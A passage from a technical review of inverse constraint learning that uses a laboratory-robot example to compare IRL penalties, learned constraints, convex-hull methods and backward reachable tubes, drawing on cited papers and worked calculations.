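With soft constraints, a penalty can fail even on the task it was learned from. Suppose the experiment can tolerate some vibration, so the rule allows staff to use the corridor on at most one trip in ten. Staff in a hurry would then use it on exactly one in ten, and IRL has to find a penalty that makes this mixture optimal. If the penalty is below 2, the corridor is better on every trip, and if it is above 2, the corridor is better on none. The penalty therefore has to be exactly 2, which makes the two routes equally good. But then using the corridor on every trip is also optimal, and a robot that does so breaks the rule.

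Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove the general result that in some constrained problems, any reward IRL could infer allows an unsafe optimal policy. Their proof uses a single state with two actions and a rule that neither action may have a probability above one half. The only permitted policy is therefore to choose each action with probability one half. IRL must give both actions the same reward, so always choosing the first action is also optimal. This happens because a problem without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a problem with constraints may not.

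They also prove that two tasks with the same constraints may have no penalty in common. In the laboratory, if staff keep to one trip in ten on ordinary days, their trips imply a penalty of exactly 2. If they also keep to one in ten on urgent days, when each unit of length costs 3, those trips imply a penalty of exactly 6, so no single penalty fits both days even though the rule is the same.

These proofs show only that IRL can't guarantee safety in some constrained problems. They rely on soft limits that good demonstrators push right up against, so they don't apply to staff who never enter the corridor. For those staff, any penalty above 6 explains their choices on both kinds of day and keeps the robot out of the corridor on both.

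Penalties also did badly in experiments. Lindner and colleagues compared three versions of IRL with their own method, which learns limits from demonstrators whose goals are unknown. One version of IRL received the demonstrators' true rewards and learned only a shared penalty as a reward correction. None of the IRL versions learned safe policies on 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain cells.

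In a driving simulator, the IRL policies usually avoided crashes, which would have reduced their reward anyway. But they broke rules that conflicted with the reward, such as speed limits and minimum distances from other cars. Violations became much more frequent when Lindner and colleagues learned the penalty from left and right turns and then rewarded the car for going straight. They think this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

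### Prices and limits

Hugessen and colleagues anticipated the objection about transfer. They point out that their learned function differs from the one ICRL would learn only in scale, so on a new task the learner can treat it as the cost in a constrained problem and find a new multiplier. They don't test this, and neither do Yue and colleagues, because they add the corrections to the new rewards as fixed penalties but use the ICRL costs as constraints. Their comparison therefore changes both how the function is learned and how it is used.

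In the laboratory example, whether the robot uses the learned function as a fixed penalty or as a limit matters much more on the new task than which algorithm produced it. IRL learned a penalty of 3 for the corridor. If the planner treats that penalty as a cost with a limit of 0 on the urgent trip, it raises the multiplier until the corridor is no longer worthwhile. The short route saves 6, so the multiplier has to exceed 2, and the robot then takes the middle route. ICRL learned a corridor cost of 1 with a multiplier of 3. If the multiplier stays at 3 on the urgent trip, the corridor penalty is again 3, and the robot drives past the experiment.

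Not every correction can become a limit, though. A bonus of 2.5 for the middle route explains the freezer trips just as well as a penalty on the corridor, but it doesn't identify anything to avoid. Hugessen and colleagues prevent this by requiring costs to be positive or pushing them towards positive values, so the learned function consists mainly of penalties.

Small errors in the learned cost also matter more when the cost is limited than when it is subtracted from the reward. Suppose the network gives the corridor a cost of 3 and, by mistake, the middle route a cost of 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 from the reward changes nothing, but under a limit of exactly 0 the same error forbids the route the staff use every day. The penalty that IRL-Plus puts on demonstrated steps reduces such errors only on floor the staff have used. Somebody still has to choose a cut-off below which a cost counts as zero,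 or allow a small total cost, as Anwar and colleagues do.

When the limit is above 0, a learned cost that explains the demonstrations can still allow an agent to exceed the true limit in a new environment. In an example from Yue and colleagues (leaving out a discount factor that affects every number equally), the true cost of entering a forbidden cell is 1 and the limit is 0.8. A learned cost of 0.85 is enough to explain why the demonstrator stays out. In a new environment, an agent that heads for the cell slips aside one time in ten, so it enters with probability 0.9. Its expected learned cost is 0.765, which is within the limit, but its expected true cost is 0.9, which exceeds it. With a limit of 0, any positive learned cost would have kept the agent out. The scale of the learned cost therefore matters for soft constraints, as it does for a penalty in the reward, although with a limit,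 a larger reward still can't justify extra violations.

### Would a very large penalty do?

A penalty of 1,000 would keep the robot out of the corridor on the urgent trip and on nearly any other. The reward falls by $w$ for each unit of length, and the corridor route is two units shorter, so the robot stays out of the corridor as long as $w$ is below 500. If the designer knows that no task will be urgent enough to reach that value, the penalty and the hard constraint always lead to the same route.

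Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove something similar for a broad class of systems without randomness. In these systems, any large enough finite penalty on failure makes the best policy both safe and optimal for the original constrained task. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. Penalties are therefore a reasonable way to enforce a known rule, but the smallest one that works depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the dynamics, and is often impossible to calculate.

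*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) shows how these combine. Suppose an unsafe action leads to failure within $H$ steps, after which the agent receives $-C$ at every step forever. At best, it earns the highest reward $r_{\max}$ until then. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ at every step. Comparing the two totals, the safe action is certain to be better if

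$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between −1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty $C$ has to exceed about 2.9 if failure comes within 10 steps, and about 194 if it can take 50. Tripling the rewards triples the required penalty.

Randomness makes the requirement stricter. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, argue for putting safety into the reward rather than designing a separate cost. For tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, they prove that the best policy minimises the chance of an unsafe ending if the reward for such an ending is below

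$$\min\left\{ R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\, \frac{D}{K} \right\}$$

$D$ is the longest expected time to the end of the task under any policy that is sure to finish. $K$ measures how much the agent's choices affect whether the task ends safely. It is 1 when outcomes are certain and approaches 0 when they are mostly luck. If $K$ is 0.1, the penalty may have to be ten times as large as when $K$ is 1.

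Their agent estimates this penalty as it learns, from the highest and lowest values it has seen, so nobody has to set it by hand. This is a practical answer to the changing-task problem because the penalty grows with the rewards. The penalty is therefore no longer fixed, and it acts much like a Lagrange multiplier.

Setting a very large penalty does no harm in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that it can cause numerical problems and poor exploration during training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for entering lava on a small grid from 0 to −5. The agent entered the lava more often when the penalty was small and learned more slowly when it was large.

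All three papers also assume that the unsafe states are known, whereas the laboratory robot has to infer them. It can't just scale up what it has learned, because turning the corridor's penalty of 3 into 1,000 would mean multiplying the whole correction by about 333, and the mistaken 0.05 on the middle route would become about 17. The middle route would then total 23, and the robot would take the long route, which totals 9, on every ordinary trip. To avoid this, it would have to decide which places are forbidden before applying the large penalty, which is the problem inverse constraint learning aims to solve.

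## Can a rule be told apart from a preference when the goal is unknown?

Most of the methods so far take the nominal reward as given. The laboratory robot assumes that staff want short trips, so it infers a rule to explain a detour of 2 units. But the staff may just dislike the corridor, perhaps because it is cold. If walking through the cold carries a penalty of 3, the short route is worth −7 to them and the middle route −6, so they take the middle route without obeying any rule.

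The freezer trips look identical in both cases, but the robot should respond differently. If the staff only dislike the cold, the robot should use the corridor, since cold doesn't bother it. If they are following a rule, the robot should stay out even when a trip is urgent. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) assumes a known reward partly to avoid this ambiguity.

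Some of the reward is easy to work out, since the robot can see that the staff are going to the freezer. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) uses a library of known plans to identify an agent's goal, then generates other plans for the same goal and compares them with what the agent did. But the method still assumes that everyone finds the same things rewarding, so it would identify the freezer as the destination without finding out whether anyone minds the cold.

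### More tasks and more people

Suppose the robot now also watches staff carry samples to the microscope, and they always go around the corridor. Each kind of trip puts a lower limit on how much they would have to dislike the corridor:

| Trip | Length saved by the corridor | Cost per unit of length | Dislike needed to explain the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezer, ordinary day | 2 | 1 | more than 2 |
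| Microscope, ordinary day | 5 | 1 | more than 5 |
| Freezer, urgent | 2 | 3 | more than 6 |
| Microscope, urgent | 5 | 3 | more than 15 |

Someone might walk 2 extra units to avoid a cold corridor, but it is less plausible that they would give up 15 units of reward in an emergency to avoid it. The detours therefore make a preference increasingly unlikely, though they can't prove that a rule exists, because a dislike worth 16 units would explain all four rows. A single trip through the corridor would be more informative. If staff used it only for urgent microscope runs, their dislike would be worth between 6 and 15 units, and the robot could rule out a hard constraint that they always obey.

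The urgent rows help only if the robot knows that those trips are urgent. If it doesn't, a freezer trip shows only that the dislike of the corridor outweighs 2 extra units of length, however much a unit matters that day. In that case, the useful trips are those where the corridor would save more distance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), which studies how much of a reward different kinds of data leave undetermined, notes earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity.

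Watching different people also helps distinguish a rule from a preference. Suppose 30% of people would dislike this corridor enough to avoid it, and the robot starts with a 5% probability that there is a rule everyone obeys. After watching one person avoid the corridor, it should raise that probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 15%. If five people with independent tastes all avoid it, the probability rises to about 96%, because it is unlikely that all five happen to dislike the corridor. Five identical trips by one person would leave the probability at 15%, since that person presumably has the same tastes every day.

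People seem to reason somewhat as if rules apply to everyone and preferences belong to individuals. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 people in the United States about a diner who might return a tray and a pedestrian who might drop litter, then compared the answers with models built on that distinction. For littering, the best model with both norms and desires correlated with people's judgments at 0.93, against 0.77 for desires alone and 0.46 for norms alone. For the tray, desires alone did nearly as well as both together. Participants also thought that a norm changes what people want, so they didn't keep rules and preferences entirely separate.

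*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes simulated agents that make the same assumption. When an agent sees others act against their apparent interests, it assigns a higher probability to a shared norm being the cause, and it pools these observations across the population. The agents learned norms from far less experience than earlier methods that learn from punishments, but they chose from a set of possible norms specified by the designers.

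### One constraint for many tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, look for one constraint that explains the demonstrations of $K$ tasks together. They still assume that the learner knows each task's reward. For task $i$, let $\Delta R_i$ be the extra reward that the learner's policy $\pi_i$ earns compared with the demonstrator's, and $\Delta C_i$ the extra cost it runs up under the constraint $c$. With $\lambda_i$ as the Lagrange multiplier, their objective adds up, over all the tasks, the same difference that Hugessen and colleagues started from:

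$$\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_K}\; \max_{\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_K \geq 0}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big( \lambda_i\, \Delta C_i - \Delta R_i \big)$$

This describes a game between the policies and the constraint, like the earlier ICRL loop but with a separate policy and multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each task. The same rule can therefore have a multiplier of 2 on an ordinary day and 6 on an urgent one. Kim and colleagues point out that this avoids the problem shown earlier, that two tasks may have no penalty in common.

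Pooling the tasks also discourages the learner from banning everything it hasn't seen. Freezer trips alone give it a small incentive to ban the long route, but if the staff use that route to reach a storeroom, the storeroom trips show that it is allowed.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that at least one round produces a constraint under which a trained policy earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator, and any extra violation of the true rule shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. They assume that the demonstrator is safe, though not necessarily optimal, and that the true rule is among the candidate constraints.

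To identify the rule exactly from many tasks, the learner would need as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs. Each policy would have to reach the limit, and none could be a mixture of the others. A 9-by-9 grid with eight moves would require 648 policies. Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding, so they also prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, the learned constraint gives nearly safe and nearly optimal behaviour on average over new tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks required grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints. However, the robot could still do badly on a rare task, which might be the urgent freezer trip.

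The first tests of the method used single tasks with Ant, a simulated walking robot. Restricted to constraints that were linear in the robot's speed or position, the method recovered the true limits almost exactly. It was less exact with noisy demonstrators, but the learned policy still earned more reward than the demonstrators and was just as safe.

A second test used a maze with ten goals along its right-hand side. The robot could pass through walls for a penalty, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. On a map of 100 cells, 64 of them open, the constraint learned from one task marked 15 open cells as walls, including seven of the ten goals. Learning a separate constraint for each task and averaging the ten gave 16 false walls, and marking a cell as a wall if any of the ten constraints did gave 33. Training one constraint on all ten tasks reproduced the map correctly. Averaging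 fails because a cell that the robot uses in one task can still be marked as a wall if the robot has no reason to enter it in the other nine.

The demonstrations covered all ten goals, so this test didn't include a new task. The learner also knew the true rewards. If the rewards it was given had left out a dislike of some part of the maze, it would have had to explain the resulting detours with extra walls. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) drops the assumption of a known reward. It splits a learned reward into a part for the task and a remainder that serves as a soft constraint. It chooses the split that makes the two parts lead to the most different behaviour, though the real reasons for someone's behaviour may not divide that way. In new scenarios, this method raised the task success rate by up to 72% over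 the next best method.

### Staying within what people have done

CoCoRL, the method of Lindner and colleagues, does not distinguish rules from preferences. It uses demonstrators whose rewards are unknown and allows the robot to behave only like a mixture of them. It describes each policy $\pi$ by its expected features $f(\pi)$, which are discounted totals of quantities such as time spent speeding. It assumes that every unknown rule limits a weighted sum of these features, so that $\phi \cdot f(\pi) \leq \xi$, where the weights $\phi$ and the limit $\xi$ are unknown.

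If policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both satisfy the rule, so does any mixture whose features are a fraction $p$ of the first and $1 - p$ of the second:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\phi \cdot \big(p f(\pi_1) + (1-p) f(\pi_2)\big) &= p\, \phi \cdot f(\pi_1) + (1-p)\, \phi \cdot f(\pi_2) \\
&\leq p\, \xi + (1-p)\, \xi = \xi
\end{aligned}
$$

The same argument works for any number of demonstrations and rules. The set of all mixtures of the demonstrations is called their convex hull, and every policy inside it is safe. With two features, the hull is the shape you get by stretching a rubber band around the demonstrations. The proof doesn't depend on the demonstrators' rewards or on how good they are at their tasks, as long as they are safe.

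Suppose three technicians push trolleys, and the two features are seconds per trip spent above walking speed and seconds spent within a metre of other people. Ana averages (2, 2), Ben (6, 3) and Chloe (3, 6). The hull is the triangle between these points. A robot could have these averages:

| Robot's averages | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | Safe | It is a mixture of 20% Ana, 40% Ben and 40% Chloe |
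| (6, 6) | Unknown | Separate limits of 6 would allow it, but a limit of 9 on the total would not |
| (7.5, 3) | Unsafe, if the technicians are optimal | Any reward that makes Ben's behaviour the best of the three makes this better still |

The last conclusion assumes that rewards are also weighted sums of the features and that each technician's reward differs between at least two of the demonstrations. If (7.5, 3) were allowed, Ben would have chosen it. This is again an inference from forgone reward, but it doesn't require knowing Ben's reward.

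Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set of policies anyone can guarantee are safe using only the demonstrations, because every policy outside it is forbidden by some rule that fits the demonstrations. The hull even excludes a robot at (0, 0), which never speeds or goes near anyone, because CoCoRL doesn't assume that less of a feature is better. In traffic, for instance, driving too slowly can be dangerous.

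No technician in the laboratory spends time in the corridor, so no mixture of their behavior includes time there either. The robot therefore stays out, whether the staff are following a rule or avoiding the cold. This is safe, but if they only dislike the cold, the robot takes a longer route unnecessarily.

Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to replaying old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. How serious this is depends on the features. If every stretch of floor is a feature, the robot can't make the trip to the microscope until it has seen somebody use that floor. If there are only a few features, each describing a possible hazard, it can go somewhere new as long as its feature totals stay inside the convex hull of the demonstrated totals. But the designer then has to know which features could matter, and the laboratory robot has no feature for vibration.

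Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in a simulated driving task at a four-way junction. The drivers had different goals (turning left, turning right or going straight) and different preferences about speed and heading, but all obeyed the same limits on speeding, getting too close to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. The learner's features were these four events, so the designers had already separated what a rule might cover from most of the drivers' possible preferences.

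CoCoRL produced safe policies in all the settings tested, and with about 200 demonstrations its policies also earned high rewards. It stayed safe when it learned from left and right turns and then had to go straight, and when it learned among cautious drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. A method that reused the best demonstrated policy couldn't handle the new direction and became unsafe among the aggressive drivers. With few demonstrations, CoCoRL sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car then stopped before the junction and earned no reward. A policy counted as safe if it kept to soft limits, which allowed collisions in up to 5% of time steps.

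*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) also keeps an agent close to behaviour that people approve of. Simulated users with different goals chose between pairs of trajectories. The method learns a range of behaviours that suit these users, then trains the agent to switch between them on a new task. Across six simulated environments, its two versions had 2% to 3% of the safety cost of an agent trained on the task reward alone, and earned over 90% of the reward of a method that knew the safety rule. Learning one reward from all the users and adding it to the task reward worked less well, partly because the learned reward also included the users' own goals. This got worse when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others.

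### Sorting people by taste

Shah and colleagues' method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference, tries to learn preferences and rules together. It assumes a known number of preference types. Type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the trips and values a trajectory $\tau$ at $R_k(\tau)$, while all types obey the same bans $C$. The probability of a trip that breaks no ban is

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \sum_{k} \pi_k\, \frac{e^{R_k(\tau)}}{Z_k(C)}$$

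where $Z_k(C)$ is the total for type $k$ over all permitted trajectories. The algorithm estimates how likely each trip is to come from each type, then adjusts the types' preferences to fit their trips. Next it adds bans with Scobee and Sastry's greedy search. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

A preference can explain why people avoid a route, in which case inferring a ban adds little. For staff who care only about distance, adding a ban on the short route to the model improves its fit by 2.08 nats per trip. If passing the coffee machine on the middle route is worth 4 to some staff, they would mostly go that way anyway, and the ban improves the fit by only 0.13 nats on their trips. If each type makes half the trips, the average gain is about 1.1 nats, nearly all of it from staff who don't care about coffee. But the algorithm has to discover that these staff exist. If it has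 seen only freezer trips, it could infer that coffee is worth 5 to everyone. The gain from adding the ban would then be 0.05 nats, below a threshold of 0.1, and the algorithm would miss the rule.

In the grass-and-rocks test described earlier, Shah and colleagues mixed ten trips by each kind of walker and removed the labels. The algorithm inferred both preferences and banned the water, but it also wrongly banned some dry cells. Neither kind of walker had a reason to visit those cells, so trips based on two preferences weren't varied enough to show that they were allowed.

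The test provides little evidence about whether the algorithm can tell a rule from a preference, because both walkers disliked water and could not enter it. The algorithm assigned water a negative value for both walkers and also inferred a ban on entering it, so it accounted for the same avoidance twice.

Sorting the trips by taste also made little difference to the bans. In the 50 runs mentioned earlier, the version with two preference types found 95.5% of the forbidden cells, and 86.9% of its bans were correct. A version that treated everyone alike found 93.5%, and 85.7% of its bans were correct. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Shah and colleagues report a much lower error than two older methods (0.027 against 0.25 and 0.36), but the version with one type also had an error of about 0.027 in its own test, so the improvement probably comes mostly from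 something other than the sorting. The user also has to say how many types there are, which would be hard to know for a real group of staff.

### When everyone avoids it for the same reason

Variety helps only if the demonstrators' other reasons for avoiding something vary. Suppose the corridor smells so bad that everyone dislikes it. Lin and Brown write each person's reward as an individual part plus a shared part, and acknowledge that this split isn't unique. If the smell lowers everyone's reward by 3, that reduction can go in the shared part or in every individual part without changing the predicted behaviour. One of the reward-learning methods that Lindner and colleagues used for comparison averages the rewards inferred from different demonstrators, on the assumption that their tastes cancel out. A taste they all share would remain after averaging and look like a constraint.

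Watching more people avoid the corridor doesn't show whether they are following a rule or share a dislike of it. Suppose that, before watching anyone, the robot assigns a 5% probability to a rule and 5% to a shared dislike. After five people avoid the corridor, each explanation has a probability of about 49%, and watching another hundred avoid it would leave the two equally likely. Watching urgent trips could still help, because people would override a dislike if the trip were urgent enough but would not break a hard constraint.

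A shared mistake is worse, because even urgent trips may not expose it. If the experiment moved out last month and nobody told the staff, they will keep avoiding the corridor on every task because they believe that entering it would ruin someone's work. A robot that infers a ban correctly infers the rule they follow, but the rule no longer protects anything. Lin and Brown's method also assumes that the crowd is right about what is safe.

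People who learn from each other don't provide independent evidence either. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulations, some groups of agents started with different beliefs about the norms and came to agree by watching one another and trying out norms that might exist. Similarly, ten technicians may avoid the corridor because they all copied one predecessor who disliked the cold. The robot should then count them as roughly one person, which leaves the chance of a rule near 15% in the earlier calculation.

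A limitation that all the demonstrators share causes the same problem. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* models this limitation as a set of actions available to the demonstrator, which is smaller than the robot's set and may be unknown. If every trolley is too wide for the corridor, sending the staff to more destinations won't reveal whether there is also a rule against using it, but watching someone without a trolley might.

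Variety can also mislead the learner if different people have different rules. If trained technicians may enter the corridor but visitors may not, pooling their trips would suggest that anyone may. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Qiao and others that sorts trajectories by the kind of demonstrator who probably produced them, then infers a separate constraint for each kind. The robot would still have to work out whether it counts as a technician or a visitor.

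How people react to each other could sometimes settle the question. In Tan and Ong's experiment, participants thought a norm less likely after someone ignored it, but more likely again if a bystander then objected. A technician who shouts at a colleague for entering the corridor is probably enforcing a rule, since few people would shout if they avoided the corridor only because it was cold. Kim, Lindner, Shah and their colleagues use only what the demonstrators do on their own tasks, so their methods would ignore the shouting. Shouting wouldn't expose a shared mistake, though, because a technician who wrongly thinks the experiment is still there would also shout.

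## Is the recovered constraint the demonstrator's actual rule?

Suppose a tree has fallen across a road, and the only rule is not to hit it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second each second, needs 40 metres to stop. A careful driver will therefore never be 30 metres from the tree at that speed, even though being there doesn't itself break the rule. A learner that looks for what the driver avoids will find the tree, and also every combination of position and speed from which the car can no longer avoid hitting it.

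Qadri and colleagues proved in 2025 that even a perfect learner with ideal demonstrations recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is generally larger than the set of states that count as failure. Better algorithms therefore won't remove this difference. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* builds on their proof.

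The same thing can happen at walking pace. Suppose the laboratory has a lobby whose door locks behind anyone who enters, and the only other way out is through the forbidden corridor. Staff would never enter the lobby, so the robot would infer that it is forbidden, even though nobody has such a rule and standing in the lobby is harmless.

### Failure sets and backward reachable tubes

The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states in which the true rule is already broken. In the road example, a state consists of the distance $x$ to the tree and the speed $v$, and the failure set is every state with $x \leq 0$.

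Let $s_t^{\pi,d}$ be the state at time $t$ of a system that starts in $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ while a disturbance $d$, such as wind, pushes it about. The backward reachable tube of the failure set is

$$\text{BRT}(\mathcal{F}) = \{\, s : \text{for every } \pi \text{ there are a } d \text{ and a } t \geq 0 \text{ with } s_t^{\pi,d} \in \mathcal{F} \,\}$$

No policy can guarantee safety from these states. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same definition with a time limit.

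Roboticists described inevitable collision states before anyone tried to learn constraints. *Inevitable collision states* defines them as states from which a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does, given how both the robot and the obstacles move. According to *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook section on motion planning, the region of such states grows with the square of the speed. For a system without drift, which can stop instantly, the region is no larger than the obstacle.

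To compute a tube, a program works out how close the system comes to failure if it does its best and the disturbance does its worst. With no disturbance, the car's margin is

$$V(x, v) = x - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

At 20 metres per second, the car can stop with 10 metres to spare if it starts braking 50 metres away, but it is 10 metres short if it starts at 30 metres. The tube is the set of states where $V \leq 0$. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that the states outside the tube form the largest set in which a controller can keep the system safe forever, but that finding this set requires a lot of computation when there are many state variables. A grid with 200 points per variable has 8 million points for three variables and 64 trillion for six.

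### Why behaviour can't separate the two

Qadri and colleagues show that two planners with the same reward have the same best policy even if one must avoid the failure set and the other must avoid the whole tube.

A policy that avoids the tube also avoids failure, because the tube contains the failure set. A policy that never fails, whatever the disturbance, also stays out of the tube, because from inside it some disturbance could force the policy into failure. A planner that forbids only the failure set and one that forbids the whole tube therefore choose from the same policies. A rule that forbids the failure set and any part of the rest of the tube would also produce this behaviour, so no number of demonstrations from that driver is enough to identify the true rule.

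This argument holds only if demonstrations never enter the tube. A driver who bets that the wind won't gust may pass through it, usually without crashing. A recording that stops one second before a crash can also end inside it.

The theorem about learning needs two more assumptions. The learner must solve each of its optimisation problems exactly, and both the learner's policy and the demonstrator's must include some randomness (the entropy term from the earlier ICRL methods), so that each visits every state its constraint permits. The proof then takes a single round of learning:

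1. The learner starts with no constraint, so its first policy visits every state, including the failure set.
2. The demonstrator never enters the failure set and so, by the argument above, never enters the tube.
3. The demonstrator does visit every state outside the tube, because of the randomness.
4. The learner trains a classifier to tell the two sets of visits apart. If $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the shares of time that the learner and the demonstrator spend in state $s$, the best possible classifier gives the score $\hat c(s) = \log\left(\rho_L(s) / \rho_E(s)\right)$.

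The score is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes, and finite everywhere else. With invented numbers for the road:

| State | Learner's share | Driver's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres away at 20 m/s | 1% | 2% | −0.69 |
| 30 metres away at 20 m/s | 1% | 0% | infinite |
| Hitting the tree | 1% | 0% | infinite |

Marking the infinite scores as forbidden gives the tube exactly.

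This proof assumes that the demonstrator goes everywhere that is safe, so the learner can treat every gap in the data as forbidden without considering forgone reward. That is a strong assumption for real demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry's model predicts that staff who avoid the corridor will take the long route to the freezer on about 5% of trips. There is a 62% chance that nobody takes it in ten trips, in which case a learner that treats every gap as forbidden would ban it. Demonstrations of many tasks help because together they cover more of the safe states, and the theorem still holds if the tasks share the same states, dynamics and rule.

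### Two cars and one obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car described by its position and heading. The car had to drive from a start to a goal around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Its nominal forward speed was 0.6, and its controls could change that speed and turn the car. Both controls ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 in the agile version and from −0.7 to 0.7 in the sluggish version. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

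Close to the obstacle, the agile car can back away because it reverses at up to 0.9, faster than any disturbance can push it. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so if it is facing the obstacle and a disturbance pushes it forward, it has to turn in time to avoid a collision.

For each car, the researchers trained demonstrators that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues and marked a state as forbidden if its score, on a scale from −1 to 1, was above 0.6. For comparison, they computed the true tubes on a grid with 200 points along each of the three state variables.

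The computed tube was larger for the sluggish car, and the learned constraints for both cars resembled their computed tubes. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations hardly covered. They stopped at about 200 tasks because each new one requires training another policy. These results are decent evidence that an imperfect learner behaves roughly as the theorem predicts, though they come from one kind of vehicle and one obstacle.

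### Moving the rule to another robot

A learned tube works well for the system it was learned from, but another robot may brake or turn differently. A lorry that brakes half as hard as the car, for example, needs 80 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

If the lorry receives the constraint learned from the car, little goes wrong. The constraint forbids being within 40 metres of the tree at 20 metres per second. To obey it all the way to a standstill, the lorry has to start braking 80 metres away, as the true rule would also require. But the lorry's planner must look far enough ahead to start braking in time, because a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second 45 metres from the tree is going to crash even though it isn't yet breaking the car's constraint.

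In the other direction, the constraint is too strict. The car would have to start braking at 80 metres when 40 would be enough. The problem is worse in the laboratory's lobby. A robot that can unlock the door from inside could go in and out safely, but it has learned from the staff's behaviour to stay out. If it ever had to make a delivery there, it would have no permitted route.

Qadri and colleagues conclude that constraints transfer well from a very agile system, whose tube is just the failure set, and badly from a sluggish system to a more agile one. They also expect excess caution when a constraint learned from a moderately agile system is applied to a sluggish one, because the sluggish robot would add its own safety margin to the one already in the constraint. This worry seems unnecessary if the first system can do everything the second can. The car could also make any manoeuvre that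 keeps the lorry safe forever, so no such manoeuvre passes through the car's tube, and the learned constraint rules none of them out.

Earlier work on inverse constraint learning mostly used agile systems, and Qadri and colleagues think this gave the impression that the methods recover the failure set itself. In the usual tests with Ant and HalfCheetah, the robot can stop just short of the forbidden area, so the tube barely extends beyond the failure set. The transfer tests by Anwar and colleagues were also unlikely to show the difference, because transferring a constraint from Ant to a disabled Ant is the harmless direction, and the point robot's constraint used only position.

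Yue and colleagues allow for new dynamics in their theory. One term in their bound on lost reward multiplies the squared error in the learned cost by the squared sine of an angle that measures how differently the two environments behave. The angle is zero when the dynamics stay the same, which fits the idea that learning the tube does no harm until the robot changes. Their grid experiments hardly test this, because the only change in dynamics is a slightly higher chance of a random move.

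### Taking the demonstrator's dynamics out of the rule

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. With scores $\hat c_1, \ldots, \hat c_n$, the combined score is

$$\hat c(s) = \min\left(\hat c_1(s), \ldots, \hat c_n(s)\right)$$

The true failure set lies inside every system's tube, so intersecting the tubes keeps it and removes states from which failure is unavoidable for only some systems. This is left for future work.

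How much intersecting constraints from different systems would help depends on which systems are available. The car's tube lies entirely inside the lorry's, so intersecting the two gives back the car's, and adding more lorries changes nothing. Pairing a vehicle that brakes well with one that swerves well would be more useful if the obstacle is a tree that doesn't block the whole road. Intersecting also makes dangerous errors more likely, because the combination permits a forbidden state if any one of the constraints does. If each of five learned constraints has an independent 5% chance of permitting a given forbidden state, the combination has a 23% chance of permitting it.

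The equivalent approach for rewards is more developed. Villin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to identify the reward. Their method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate, then collects demonstrations where they are expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. However, their guarantee assumes a bounded reward, so it doesn't cover a hard constraint.

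The learner can also describe states by features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the road learner uses position but not speed, its data will include drivers who brake in time and sometimes creep up to a metre from the tree, so it will infer that only the tree itself is forbidden. Qadri and colleagues also require, as is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, that the new system be able to match the demonstrator's behaviour in those features. They don't discuss the risk that leaving out a feature could hide the real rule. If that rule is to go slowly near an experiment, a learner without speed data will find staff at every position and infer no rule.

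A learner can instead model the motion separately from the constraint, as the methods based on the KKT conditions do. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) uses one model to represent the geometric constraint on keypoints, which are points tracked in camera images, and another to predict how the keypoints move. The planner treats the constraint as hard and allows for bounded prediction errors, which it estimates from held-out data. In principle, someone could then swap in a new robot's motion model and keep the constraint.

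### When the tube is what you want

The tube can be more useful than the failure set for a robot whose dynamics will not change. Yang and Sibai use inverse constraint learning for this reason in their October 2025 paper on neural control barrier functions.

A control barrier function $B(s)$ is positive in states the robot can keep safe. In its simplest form, the robot must always have an action for which

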